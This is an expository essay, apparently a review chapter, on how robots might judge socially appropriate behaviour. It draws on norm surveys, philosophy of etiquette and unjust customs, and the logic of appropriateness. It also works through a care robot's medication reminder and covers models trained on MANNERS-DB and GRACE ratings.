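These results bear on how the FASA model treats culture. Bellon and colleagues discuss theories of culture under the situation rather than under customary standards, where one might expect them. There is a good argument for their choice, because people from different cultures may interpret the same scene as different situations. But a designer who took the classification too literally might treat a Swedish library and an Ethiopian one as unrelated situations. One norm for libraries with a small local correction would probably predict people's judgements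 better.

National averages are of limited use to a robot in a particular household, which may have its own rules about phones at dinner. The survey also relied on convenience samples. At least 55% of the participants were students, and the average age was 27. A care home that adopted these ratings would apply young people's standards to much older residents.

To find out how norms change, Eriksson and colleagues compared their ratings with those Michele Gelfand and colleagues collected between 2000 and 2003. The main comparison covers 12 behaviours in 22 societies. The table gives half of them.

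| Behaviour | Average change in rating | Societies where the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 22 of 22 |
| Listening on headphones | +0.48 | 21 of 22 |
| Eating | +0.28 | 19 of 22 |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 13 of 22 |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 3 of 22 |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 4 of 22 |

The general trend towards permissiveness that gives the paper its title is tiny, about 0.03 of a point. The changes for particular behaviours are larger and highly consistent across societies. A robot that relied on ratings from the early 2000s would still judge most behaviours correctly, but it would rate crying as less appropriate than people now do, and flirting as more appropriate.

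The researchers had expected people to become more tolerant of vulgar behaviour, but the more vulgar a behaviour was, the less its rating tended to rise. They suggest that people now see vulgarity as a way of offending others and so as a kind of harm. This explanation is plausible for flirting but less so for cursing, which they also give as an example, because the average rating for cursing rose slightly. The study covers only two points in time, so it cannot show whether attitudes to flirting changed gradually or within a few years.

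### Whether custom gives anyone a reason to act

Surveys can establish that a custom exists, but someone may still ask why they should follow it. In 1972 the philosopher Philippa Foot illustrated this with the rule that an invitation written in the third person should be answered in the third person. The rule applies even to people who think it silly. In this it resembles a moral rule and differs from the advice to catch the early train, which no longer applies if the traveller decides to stay at home. Yet few people would say that the rule alone gives someone who doesn't care about etiquette a reason to obey it.

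Foot was mainly interested in morality. She argued that if a rule of etiquette can apply to everybody without giving everybody a reason to act, then the fact that moral rules apply to everybody does not prove that they do give such a reason. She later gave up her sceptical view of morality, but her point about etiquette does not depend on it.

People who don't care about etiquette for its own sake may still have reasons to follow a custom, and these depend on the kind of norm. With a coordination norm, the fact that others follow it is reason enough, since someone who offers the left hand when everyone else offers the right will fumble the handshake. Someone who shares an office kitchen has a selfish reason to leave the dishes, so the reason to wash them must be fairness or fear of the others' disapproval. A suitor has reason to buy an expensive ring only if he wants it to send a signal and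 the other person would understand that signal.

Sarah Buss, also a philosopher, argued in 1999 that this leaves out the main point of manners, which is to let people acknowledge one another's dignity. Her view suggests a comparison with language. The word "thanks" is an arbitrary way to express gratitude, but a person who never expresses any gratitude does more than break an arbitrary rule. Similarly, a culture may require guests to take off their shoes or to keep them on, but a guest who knows the custom and ignores it treats the hosts as if they didn't matter. If people owe each other the recognition respect that Darwall described, they also have a moral reason to follow the customs that express it.

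Buss's account explains greetings, apologies and not interrupting well, but it is less convincing for the third-person reply or the fish fork, which may express little beyond familiarity with the rules. Following even pointless rules sometimes shows that one has taken trouble for others, as a defender of Buss could say. But when a guest struggles with the cutlery and picks up the wrong fork, a host shows more respect by using the wrong fork too than by following the rule.

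Psychologists draw a similar line between manners and morals. According to Elliot Turiel's social domain theory, even young children distinguish conventional rules from moral ones. *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that conventional rules depend on agreement or authority and help people to coordinate, while moral rules concern welfare, justice and rights, and people think moral violations are wrong even where no rule forbids them. Researchers can tell which kind a rule is by asking children whether the act would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Children tend to say yes for wearing pyjamas to school but no for hitting.

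The test doesn't always separate moral rules from customary ones. In experiments that Shaun Nichols published in 2002, people thought it wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his own glass of water before drinking it, and many still thought so if the host had given permission. The act harms nobody, and the rule against it looks like table manners, but disgust apparently made people treat it like a moral rule.

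Queues are also hard to classify. Zeng and colleagues count waiting one's turn as a convention, whereas Diekmann's scheme treats it as a way of distributing waiting time, which is a matter of fairness. It is probably both. A shop can replace its queue with numbered tickets, so the particular system is conventional, but under either system a person who pushes in takes other people's time. Laughing in a library is a similar case. People object to many everyday breaches of manners because they are inconsiderate, and that objection is partly moral.

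### Unjust customs

Some customs express disrespect. In 1963 a lawyer in an Alabama court addressed Mary Hamilton, a Black civil rights worker, as "Mary". She refused to answer until he called her Miss Hamilton, and the judge jailed her for contempt. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction the following year. The lawyer was following a custom by which white Southerners denied Black adults the titles they used for one another. Buss's account helps to explain why this mattered so much, since these titles acknowledged a person's dignity and the custom reserved that acknowledgement for white people.

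The lawyer's way of addressing her was socially appropriate under a purely descriptive definition, which counts any action that fits the norms in force as appropriate, however unjust those norms are. Bellon and colleagues reject this definition for their own concept. They hold that any action that violates a regulative norm of ethics is socially inappropriate, even if it is usual.

Researchers can test the descriptive definition by asking people what they find appropriate, or watching what they sanction, without first settling what is just. The definition also lets historians say that a custom was both well established and wrong. But calling an action appropriate in this sense does not mean that it should be done, and a machine built to behave appropriately by this definition would have said "Mary".

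The result also depends on whose judgement counts. Hamilton was obviously concerned, and she did not think "Mary" was appropriate. If an action is appropriate only when everyone concerned accepts it, many unjust customs fail this test without any appeal to ethics. But some still pass, because people sometimes accept customs that are unfair to them, especially if they have never known any others.

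The ethical override avoids these problems but creates others. Someone has to decide which norms are justified. Bellon and colleagues suggest consulting ethics research and the opinions of ethics councils, but experts disagree, and a council in Alabama in 1963 might well have sided with the judge. Researchers could also no longer determine what is appropriate by collecting ratings, because any result might be overridden. Finally, the override makes an ethical judgment part of the social one, although Bellon and colleagues warn against conflating the two.

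The override makes the lawyer's form of address inappropriate, but it does not make Hamilton's refusal to answer appropriate, since witnesses customarily answer questions. Bellon and colleagues say only that it is a separate question whether socially inappropriate behaviour can be ethically necessary. On their definition, she may have had no appropriate option, because answering meant going along with a form of address that denied her respect, and refusing broke the custom of the court. That may fairly describe how unjust customs affect people, but it means that someone in her position needs more guidance than a judgement about what is appropriate.

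Keeping the two verdicts separate seems clearer for designers. They can record what people in a given place find appropriate, including their prejudices, and then exclude whatever is unjust before the machine acts on it. The machine would behave much as it would under the override, but anyone could check what had been excluded and why.

Such a check will catch only the injustices that designers recognise. Coggins and Steinert imagine a western European company that programs a robot receptionist to ask visitors to uncover their faces, as people there commonly expect in a workplace. Nobody intends any disrespect, but some Muslim women would have reason to object. Coggins and Steinert call this a norm bias. They describe the women as wearing a hijab, but a hijab normally leaves the face uncovered, while a niqab covers it. Their mistake, made while writing about this bias, suggests that a design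 team might easily confuse the garments too.

### Human customs and machines

The customs described so far are rules for people, and it is not obvious that they apply to machines. Reeves and Nass (1996) argued in *The Media Equation* that people automatically treat computers and other media by the rules they use for one another. Their explanation was that human brains evolved when only people behaved socially, so people respond socially to anything that seems social.

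In one experiment, 22 people worked through 20 facts about Americans on a computer that displayed only text and buttons. The computer then tested them and praised its own performance. Half the participants evaluated it on the same machine, and the other half on a different machine across the room. Those who used the same machine gave higher ratings on 20 of 22 adjectives, and their answers varied less, as if they wanted to spare its feelings. All the participants were experienced computer users, and all denied that they would ever be polite to a computer.

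Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 participants at a Dutch university. Both groups averaged 5.7, whereas the original groups had averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. She also raises the possibility that participants who were used to the cloud assumed the two computers were connected, and so were polite to both.

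*Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer respond to computers socially, while those aged 43 to 51 still do. The older group is roughly the generation of the students in the original study. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the response is a fixed feature of human brains. It also complicates the idea that people respond this way because computers are new to them, since computers are not new to people in their forties. Perhaps people keep the habits they formed when they first used a technology. Gambino, Fox and Ratan, in *Building a Stronger CASA*, argue that the theory needs expanding because people, technologies and the ways they interact have changed.

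Studies of what people consider acceptable from machines have produced mixed results. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* describes experiments by Malle, Voiklis and colleagues in which participants thought it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four. They also blamed a human considerably more for acting than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot almost equally for either. Komatsu and colleagues, however, found that people judged humans and robots the same way. Life-and-death dilemmas are also a poor guide to everyday behaviour, such as whether a robot should greet people.

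Zeng and colleagues studied customs closer to everyday life with 36 Chinese preschoolers. The children learned that some humans and robots followed conventions such as queuing and others broke them. They then chose which characters to save from a runaway vehicle and rated how appropriate their choice was. The ratings were similar for humans and robots. In a second study, in which the characters had behaved morally or immorally, children thought it more appropriate to save an immoral human than an immoral robot. The direct comparison between the two studies was not statistically significant, so the contrast is only suggestive. The children were also judging a rescue, not whether a robot should wait its turn, which researchers could ask them directly.

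How easily human norms transfer to robots probably depends on the kind of norm. Coordination norms transfer most easily, because they require only that the robot behave predictably. If people in a corridor keep to the right, a robot that does the same is easier to pass. Some uncertainty remains even here, as *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) mentions a system with this rule built in but calls for more research on whether people expect robots to follow human norms.

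Distribution norms are less straightforward, since a robot has no use for a fair share. *Effects of morality and reputation on sharing behaviors in human-robot teams* reports that people share more willingly with human partners than with robots, which seems reasonable. But a robot often acts for somebody. If it queues at a pharmacy for a patient who can't walk, the patient waits longer when someone pushes in front of it, and other people wait longer if the robot pushes in.

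Following a norm is also different from enforcing it. Coggins and Steinert give the example of a robot that ignores commands containing swear words. The robot could avoid swearing without ignoring these commands, and its designers would be imposing their standards on users who have every right to swear at home.

When a robot has to respond to a broken norm, the right response may depend on the country. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, surveyed 22,863 people and found that gossip is more acceptable in countries where physical confrontation and ostracism are less acceptable. A household robot that chose gossip because it looks gentler would tell the neighbours what it had seen.

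Norms that serve as signals transfer worst to machines. A neighbour's handwritten letter of condolence means something partly because the neighbour gave up part of an evening to write it. A robot could produce the same letter in a few seconds, so the letter would not be evidence that anybody had taken any trouble.

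## Combining the factors into one judgement

A designer who has considered all five factors still has to choose one action for the robot. Suppose Ines, who is 81, lives alone with a care robot that reminds her at six every evening to take a heart tablet. One evening at six, she is having coffee with a neighbour she knows slightly. The robot can announce the reminder aloud, send it silently to her watch, or wait, since the tablet can be an hour late without harm. The robot has a reason to speak because the tablet is due, but the neighbour's presence is a reason not to.

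Bellon and colleagues give no rule for weighing the factors, but other researchers have proposed ways to combine several considerations into one decision. Some think people follow rules, others add up scores, and others look at who is about to learn what about whom. The robot would sometimes act differently depending on which proposal it followed.

### What a person like me does in a situation like this

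James March, who studied decision-making in organisations, argued in 1994 that people often decide by asking what a person like them does in a situation like this. He called this the logic of appropriateness and contrasted it with the logic of consequence, in which people compare the likely results of their options and choose the best.

Weber, Kopelman and Messick (2004), in *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas*, turned March's question into a sequence of steps. A person first identifies the kind of situation they are in by matching it to familiar kinds of event. Their identity, which includes their roles, personality, values and past experience, influences the match. The resulting definition of the situation suggests a set of options, and the person applies a rule to choose one. The rule may be a law, a social norm or a rule of thumb such as "age before beauty". Identity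 also matters at this step, because people with different values may prefer different rules.

One example is a queue for concert tickets. Someone who recognises the queue knows that they may join a friend near the front, so they look for one, see nobody they know and go to the back. In an airport queue, a traveller who is about to miss a flight may ask the others to let them go ahead. In both queues, everyone knows that it is wrong to run to the front and push in.

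Weber and colleagues were mainly interested in social dilemmas, like that of the unwashed dishes in the shared office kitchen. An experiment by Bettenhausen and Murnighan, which they review, shows how much past experience can matter in these dilemmas. Participants played buyers from two companies bidding for a limited supply of truffles. If both bid low, both made a good profit, but a buyer who bid high against a low bidder made the largest profit. Over two sessions, the researchers' confederates established either a cooperative or a competitive norm in each group. The participants then formed new pairs without confederates. Pairs in which both people had experienced cooperation cooperated more than the other pairs, although the possible profits were the same for everyone.

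This fits March's account, since people with different histories saw the same task as different kinds of situation. But it does not rule out the logic of consequence, because the game was repeated and the participants' histories also changed what they expected their partners to do. A calculating buyer who expects cooperation has good reason to keep it going. Weber and colleagues themselves think that calculation predicts behaviour well when a decision is less social, when money is prominent or when the occasion calls for careful deliberation.

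Bellon and colleagues relate the three elements to their own factors: recognition to the situation, identity to individual circumstances, and rules to customary standards. Recognition and identity come first because they determine which rules a person will consider. Relations have no separate counterpart among the three elements, though the features of the situation include power and status. *The Herdsman and the Sheep, Mouton, or Kivsa?*, a later chapter on the same framework, adds group culture as a fourth element, which makes the framework more complete but gives the person more to reconcile.

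The scheme's main weakness is that several rules can apply at once. Weber and colleagues describe three circumstances in which people stop and think about which rule to use, but they don't explain what people should conclude. People's values may conflict, as when someone wants to save water for the community but also to look after their family. They may know that others expect something of them without knowing what, as when they unexpectedly meet the Queen. Or the situation may be unclear.

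### Learned patterns or payoffs

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) propose how people might answer March's question. They model a person as having something like a large language model in the brain. A language model learns from a lot of text and produces likely continuations of its input. Leibo and colleagues suggest that people similarly absorb patterns from their culture and complete them when they act.

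*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who sees an apple and a banana on the table. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. The model does not assign numerical values to the fruit or to Bob's goodwill. It treats comparing options by their expected value as just another pattern that people can learn, one that is appropriate in an economics department.

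They define a norm in terms of sanctions and conventions. A sanction is anything people say or do that conveys approval or disapproval. A convention is a pattern that people reproduce because of precedent, so they would behave differently if the precedents had been different. A behaviour is normative if a large group of people, mostly strangers to one another, have a convention of showing approval of it or disapproval of the alternative. The norm therefore depends on what people conventionally sanction, even if many of them behave otherwise. If half the audience at a cinema look at their phones and people conventionally glare at them for it, the norm is still to put the phone away.

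The volleyball team's tolerance of lateness is not a norm by this definition, because it applies only within one team. Leibo and colleagues treat conduct among friends and relatives separately, since it depends on what those people have done before. For example, friends may take turns paying for dinner, and only they know whose turn it is. A care robot would need to know both Ines's own habits and the expectations that the neighbour shares with everyone else.

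The main rival is rational-choice theory, and its strongest version treats norms as equilibria that sanctions hold in place. In the office kitchen, for example, nobody gains by leaving the dishes once everyone expects enough disapproval for it. The theory thus predicts how strong the disapproval has to be and what will happen if people stop disapproving. Some versions assume that people repeat what has worked for them before rather than calculate, so the fact that good manners are mostly automatic is not evidence against the theory.

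Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour, but object that the theorist has to supply the payoffs from outside the theory, usually with little evidence, and that small changes in the payoffs can reverse the result. Rational-choice theory also tends to treat preferences as given, while their own theory is meant to explain how people acquire them. They cite a study of Hadza bow makers in which experts did not understand some of the trade-offs in their own designs and justified the designs as the Hadza way. Someone who had worked out the best bow from an accurate understanding of bows should have known about those trade-offs. But copying skilled elders can also be sensible for someone who would otherwise go hungry while experimenting, so the study does not settle the matter.

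The claim that pattern completion is the simpler theory is doubtful. It has only one mechanism, but that mechanism contains everything a person has learned from their culture, which is a lot to assume. The theory can also fit almost any result. Suppose washing up suddenly became much more trouble. Rational-choice theory predicts that people will stop once the trouble outweighs the disapproval. Pattern completion seems to predict that they will carry on out of habit, but if they stopped, one could say that they had learned the pattern of avoiding trouble.

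The theory makes some predictions that could be proved wrong. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone. They expect implicit norms to prevail when the two conflict, and they compare this to language models, in which training shapes behaviour more reliably than instructions do. But in Kim and colleagues' New Year episodes, reversing the household's rules made almost no difference to how well the models did. The test was small and the stakes were low, but it suggests that stated rules can override trained habits in machines more easily than the comparison implies.

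### Enough standing for directions but not for a bed

Mascarenhas, Degens and colleagues (2016) use numerical calculations in *Modeling Culture in Intelligent Virtual Agents*, unlike Leibo and colleagues. Their social importance model controls characters in *Traveller*, a game that teaches young adults about cultural differences. The model simplifies Kemper's theory of status and power by keeping only status.

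Each character attributes some social importance, or standing, to every other character. Standing is the sum of several values, such as one for being a person and one for belonging to the same group. Every request requires a certain amount of standing, and it is appropriate only if the recipient attributes at least that much to the character making it. Characters therefore have to estimate how much standing others attribute to them. A character who asks for too much loses standing.

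Bellon and colleagues retell an example set in a bar. Paul needs somewhere to sleep and is talking to John, who belongs to the same group. Paul estimates his standing with John as follows:

standing = 20 (a person) + 5 (a member of the group) = 25

Asking the way to a hotel carries a penalty of 10, so Paul may ask. Asking to stay the night at John's place would save him the price of a room, but it carries a penalty of 60, so he may not.

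To represent another culture, a designer changes the values. In a more collectivist culture, group membership counts for more and outsiders lose more. The first row of the following table uses the original values, and the other two rows use invented ones.

| Value for insiders / outsiders | Insider's standing | Outsider's standing | An insider may ask for | An outsider may ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
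| +5 / −5 | 25 | 15 | Directions | Directions |
| +20 / −15 | 40 | 5 | Directions | Neither |
| +40 / −15 | 60 | 5 | Directions and a bed | Neither |

The costs can change too. In the game, joining other people's conversation requires more standing in a more collectivist culture.

Mascarenhas and colleagues tested the model with 37 Dutch and 35 Portuguese participants, who had to ask characters in a beach bar the way to their hotel. The Netherlands scores 80 and Portugal 27 on a well-known scale of individualism. The Portuguese rated the collectivist characters' behaviour towards them as more appropriate than the Dutch did (p = 0.034). The researchers had also expected the Dutch to rate the individualist characters more positively than the Portuguese did, but found no significant difference (p = 0.325). Some Portuguese participants thought it strange that the individualist characters invited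 them to sit down straight away, though others may have found it friendly.

The experiment supports the claim that people from different countries judge coolness towards strangers differently. It provides little evidence on whether standing is a sum, because any model that made the characters more reserved with outsiders could have produced the same ratings. The designers also chose the values themselves, guided by theories of culture, and nobody had measured whether asking for a night's lodging requires six times as much standing as asking for directions.

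### Who may learn what about whom

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity as an account of privacy, most fully in her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*. She argued that privacy means letting information flow only as the norms of its context allow, rather than keeping it secret. A patient can tell a doctor things that would be out of place in a job interview without losing any privacy. If the doctor passes the same information to the patient's employer, that flow breaks a norm.

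Five elements describe a flow of information. If the robot announced Ines's heart tablet aloud, they would be as follows:

- Sender: the robot
- Recipient: the neighbour, who would overhear
- Subject: Ines
- Type of information: her medication
- Transmission principle: the condition under which the information may pass on, which for a carer is usually confidence or the patient's consent

Changing any one element can change the judgement. The first step in assessing a new practice is to compare its flows with the established norms. A flow that breaks them is at first considered a violation, but Nissenbaum allows that it may still be justified if it serves the purposes of the context and people's wider interests better than the old norms.

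In 2006 Adam Barth, Nissenbaum and others expressed the idea in formal logic. In their version, a flow of information is acceptable only if at least one norm permits it and it satisfies every norm that restricts it.

Contextual integrity covers less than the other two approaches, because it applies only to information. A guest who puts his feet on Ines's table may be rude without revealing anything about anyone.

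### One reminder, changed one factor at a time

To apply the social importance model to Ines's reminder, suppose that the robot has a standing of 20 with her. Interrupting her with a message to her watch requires a standing of 10, and mentioning her medicine in front of somebody else requires 30. These values are invented.

When the neighbour is in the room, all three approaches imply that the robot should send the message to the watch rather than make an announcement. Under the logic of appropriateness, this is a social visit, and a good carer does not discuss a patient's medicine in front of guests. In the social importance model, the robot has enough standing to send the message but not to make the announcement. Under contextual integrity, an announcement would give the neighbour medical information without Ines's consent, while the message would reach only Ines.

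The following table changes one factor at a time and leaves everything else as it was. "Aloud" means the robot may speak in front of the visitor.

| What changes | Logic of appropriateness | Social importance model | Contextual integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of action: the reminder is about watering the plants | Aloud, in a pause | Aloud, if this costs 20 or less | Aloud |
| Situation: the neighbour has started to cry about her late husband | Wait | Message now | Message, with no guidance on when |
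| Individual circumstances: Ines has said that anyone may hear about her tablets | Aloud | Message | Aloud |
| Relations: the visitor is the daughter who fills Ines's pillbox | Aloud | Message | Aloud |
| Customary standards: Ines's friends all discuss their tablets over coffee | Aloud | Aloud, if the setting for culture lowers the cost to 20 | Aloud |

The logic of appropriateness gives a sensible answer in every row, but only because the person filling in the table supplies the common sense. The approach does not settle whether the daughter's visit counts as "family care". Another designer might class it as a social visit, as before, and keep the robot quiet. To put the approach into a machine, someone would have to provide the list of situations and the rules for each.

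The social importance model gives answers that anybody can check, but three of them are poor. The robot's message buzzes on Ines's wrist while she is comforting her neighbour, because the model assigns an action the same cost on every occasion. A designer could define "interrupting someone who is comforting a friend" as a separate action with a higher cost, but would have to think of it beforehand. The model also treats the daughter like the neighbour, because it compares the robot's request only with the robot's standing with Ines and ignores the third person in the room.

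The model's answer is also too cautious when Ines has said that she doesn't mind. In *Traveller*, all the characters in a group share the same costs, so one person's wishes don't change them. Contextual integrity handles this case easily, since consent is one of its transmission principles. But it doesn't account for the neighbour's tears, because a message sent at a terrible moment reveals no more than one sent at a good moment.

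### Where adding scores fails

Suppose that after a year of good service Ines has grown fond of the robot, and its standing with her has risen from 20 to 35. Announcing her medicine in company still counts 30 against it, so the robot may now tell the neighbour about her heart. But Ines's affection for the robot has no bearing on what the neighbour should know. Adding the scores lets an advantage in one respect make up for a fault in another, much as the politeness formula lets enough courtesy excuse any request.

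In some cases, no choice of numbers will solve the problem. For example, Ines might be planning a surprise party for her daughter, with the neighbour helping. The robot then has two reminders to give, one about her tablets and one about ordering the cake.

| | Daughter listening | Neighbour listening |
|---|---|---|
| Tablets | Fine | Not fine |
| Cake | Not fine | Fine |

Suppose that each reminder and each listener has a score, and that the robot may speak if the two scores add up to at least some threshold, c. The two acceptable cases require:

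tablets + daughter ≥ c

cake + neighbour ≥ c

Added together, these mean that the four scores total at least 2c. The two unacceptable cases require:

tablets + neighbour < c

cake + daughter < c

Together, these mean that the same four scores total less than 2c, which is a contradiction. Whatever scores the designer chooses, the robot will spoil the surprise, reveal the tablets to the neighbour or withhold a reminder it could have given. The designer has to score each combination of reminder and listener, not the reminder and the listener separately. Contextual integrity avoids the problem because its verdict depends on all the elements of an information flow in combination.

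Other cases need a veto, a rule that excludes an option whatever its merits. Suppose the robot scores its options from 0 to 5 each for promptness, clarity and friendliness, and deducts 10 for revealing medical information without consent. A prompt, clear and friendly announcement to the neighbour would score 15 − 10 = 5. A clumsy message to Ines's watch might score only 4, so the robot would make the announcement. Raising the deduction to 16 would act as a veto, because the merits add up to at most 15, but anyone who later added a fourth merit would disable it without noticing. It is safer to exclude such options first, as with unjust customs, and score only the rest.

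### Conflicts and missing information

Vetoes can conflict too. Suppose Ines has to take a different tablet exactly on time, her watch is charging in the bedroom and the neighbour shows no sign of leaving. A robot that must never reveal her medication or let her miss a dose seems to have no acceptable option.

March's question does not resolve this, because Ines's carers value both her health and her privacy. According to Weber and colleagues, this kind of conflict makes people stop and deliberate. A thoughtful carer would probably look for another option, such as asking Ines to come into the kitchen for a moment. This interrupts the visit and may make the neighbour curious, but Ines gets her tablet and the neighbour doesn't learn what it is for. A robot can do the same only if its designers have included such an option or it can generate one itself.

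The social importance model can go badly wrong here because it never weighs the value of help against the standing needed to give it. Mascarenhas and colleagues have their characters choose the most valuable help that the other person's standing justifies, but avoid any action that requires more standing than they themselves have. This second rule is a strict veto that depends on how well liked the character is. If Ines collapsed and the neighbour needed to know about her heart condition, a robot with a standing of 20 would withhold that information because revealing it requires a standing of 30.

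Under contextual integrity, the answer depends on whether the norms of care include an exception for emergencies. They usually do, since few people would object to a carer telling a bystander what the ambulance crew need to know. The veto on revealing Ines's medication should therefore include a narrow exception for emergencies from the start. A late tablet may justify calling Ines into the kitchen, but not giving the neighbour her medical history.

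The robot may also lack information. Suppose it can see that Ines has company but can't tell who it is. Weber and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure what situation they are in may consider the rules for several possibilities. A robot could do this by choosing an action that would be acceptable whether the visitor was a neighbour, a daughter or a nurse. The message to the watch would be acceptable in all three cases, unlike the announcement.

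In the social importance model, a gap in the robot's knowledge can easily go unnoticed. If Paul did not know whether John considered him part of the group, neither the bonus for insiders nor the deduction for outsiders would apply, and his standing would be 20. This looks as definite as 25 or 15, although it results from ignorance. Bellon and colleagues also describe a character as initially assuming that others share its beliefs. Paul's confidence that he is welcome may therefore rest only on his own liking for John.

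Barth's version of contextual integrity handles missing information more strictly. If the robot cannot identify the recipient, it cannot show that any norm permits the flow, so it must not speak. This protects Ines's privacy, but if she doesn't notice her watch, she may miss the tablet. Silence is a reasonable default only when the tablet can wait an hour.

None of the three approaches helps if the robot does not detect the visitor. Its evidence will then support the conclusion that Ines is alone with it, so it will announce the heart tablet in front of the visitor.

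## Learning the judgement from human ratings

The designers of *Traveller* had to decide for themselves how much standing a character needs before asking for a bed. A robot's designers could ask people to rate how appropriate actions are in different scenes, instead of writing such rules themselves. They would then adjust the numbers inside a program until its output comes close to the ratings. If this succeeds, the program can also score actions in scenes that nobody has rated.

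To test the program, researchers train it on some of the ratings and compare its predictions with the rest. The root-mean-square error, called the error from here on, is the typical size of a miss in points on the rating scale, with large misses counting extra. The correlation measures how closely predictions and ratings rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Both matter because a program that answers 3 to every question on a five-point scale seldom misses by much, yet it gives good and bad actions the same score.

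### Sixteen actions in a living room

MANNERS-DB was the first large collection of such ratings for household robots. Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes presented it in the first version of *Mind Your Manners!* in 2020, and in more detail in the journal version in 2022. They used software for making video games to generate pictures of a living room, randomly varying the number and position of adults, children and animals, which way everyone faced, and whether music was playing. They trained and tested their programs on 750 of these scenes.

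For each scene, about 15 people recruited online rated how appropriate it would be for the robot to do each of eight things, such as vacuuming, mopping, carrying warm food or starting a conversation. The scale ran from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In some scenes the robot would act within a circle drawn around it and in others along an arrow, making 16 actions altogether. The raters also had to explain their scores in their own words and say whether the picture contained a child or an animal, so that the researchers could catch anyone who wasn't paying attention.

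Individual raters agreed rather weakly. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that lies between scenes rather than between people rating the same scene. For single ratings, it was 0.34 for mopping within the circle and only 0.04 for carrying drinks along the arrow. Averages over all of a scene's raters were more dependable, at 0.86 and 0.35. The paper suggests that carrying drinks is less intrusive and harder to judge. But the correlation can also be low when people hardly disagree. If nearly everyone thinks a robot may carry drinks in any of the scenes, ratings differ little between scenes, and most of the variation comes from whether somebody happened to tick 4 or 5.

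The further the robot was from the nearest person, the more appropriate people found vacuuming, mopping and carrying tables or chairs, and the less appropriate they found starting a conversation. A general rule such as "keep your distance" would therefore not suit every action. People rated conversation highest when the robot and the nearest person faced each other, and the other actions highest when neither faced the other, though direction made little difference for actions involving food and drink.

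Conversation scored highest at the closest range, and its score fell steadily with distance. The researchers had expected it to score poorly at very close range and best a little further off, because earlier studies had found that people want some space when they first meet a robot. Perhaps the raters felt no urge to step back because they were looking at pictures of a robot in front of a stranger.

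### Learning a new action without losing the old ones

A neural network learns from these ratings. It receives 29 numbers describing a scene, such as the distance to the nearest child, and returns a score for each action. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights.

A household robot would probably learn its tasks over months or years. Training on a new task changes the same weights that store the results of earlier training, so a robot that learns when to serve drinks may lose what it had learned about vacuuming. Computer scientists call this catastrophic forgetting.

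Tjomsland and colleagues reduced it with a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight is a range of plausible values with a mean and a spread, σ. The spread is large while the data have hardly settled the weight's value. During training, the spread also determines how fast the mean may change:

learning rate for a weight's mean = σ × general learning rate

With the paper's initial general rate of 0.06, a weight with a spread of 0.5 would have a learning rate of 0.03, and one with a spread of 0.01 would have a rate of 0.0006. New tasks therefore mostly change the weights that earlier tasks left uncertain. The Bayesian network protected the more certain weights in this way only when it learned in stages. The table shows the average error over all 16 actions.

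| | All 16 actions at once | Two batches of eight | One action at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Bayesian network | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

Learning one action at a time more than doubled the ordinary network's error but raised the Bayesian network's by less than a third. Forgetting caused only part of these increases, since each action also had an eighth as many training examples. But both networks had this disadvantage, so it can't explain the difference between them.

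The Bayesian network also helps to identify why a prediction is uncertain. Each time it runs, it draws its weights afresh from their ranges, so its answer varies a little. The researchers ran it 100 times on the same scene and split the uncertainty into two parts:

total uncertainty = variance of the 100 predictions + average of the 100 noise estimates

The variance of the predictions is called epistemic uncertainty and comes from a lack of similar training data. The noise estimate is called aleatoric uncertainty and reflects disagreement in the ratings. If the variance of the predictions is 0.8 and the average noise estimate is 0.2, the robot's training data contains too few similar scenes, and more ratings would help. If they were 0.1 and 1.2 instead, more ratings would mostly confirm that people disagree, and the robot would do better to ask the person it is about to disturb.

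The models were less accurate on fine distinctions. In one scene, where several people stood close to the robot, raters thought carrying warm food was less appropriate than carrying cold food or drinks, but none of the models predicted this difference.

### Adding people's explanations

In *GRACE*, Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues (2024) built a system that handles scenes differently depending on whether people agree about them. They used MannersDB+, a larger collection with 1,000 scenes for each of three robots (Nao, Pepper and PR2), covering nine actions.

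GRACE first predicts whether people would agree about a scene. If it predicts agreement, it relies on a language model, which receives a written description of the scene and gives a probability for each score from 1 to 5. GRACE multiplies each score by its probability and adds the results. For example, if the probabilities were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, the predicted score would be 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.9 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 3.1.

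If people would probably disagree, a second network corrects the language model's scores using a person's explanation. The researchers reduced explanations to seven topics, such as safety, crowding, and whether people are busy or available. For example, "There is a child next to the robot" might count as a safety concern. The network can also run in reverse, generating possible reasons for a set of scores. Given the scores for a scene with a person lying on a sofa, but no description of the scene, it produced the reason that the person was unavailable.

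The language model GPT-4o alone had an error of 1.37 and a correlation of 0.34 with people's scores. GRACE with GPT-4o reached 1.10 and 0.52. These errors are much larger than those for MANNERS-DB, mainly because GRACE has to match individual scores, while the earlier networks predicted averages, which vary less. The error alone can mislead, since the older language model Flan-T5's error of 1.30 was smaller than GPT-4o's, but its correlation was only 0.25.

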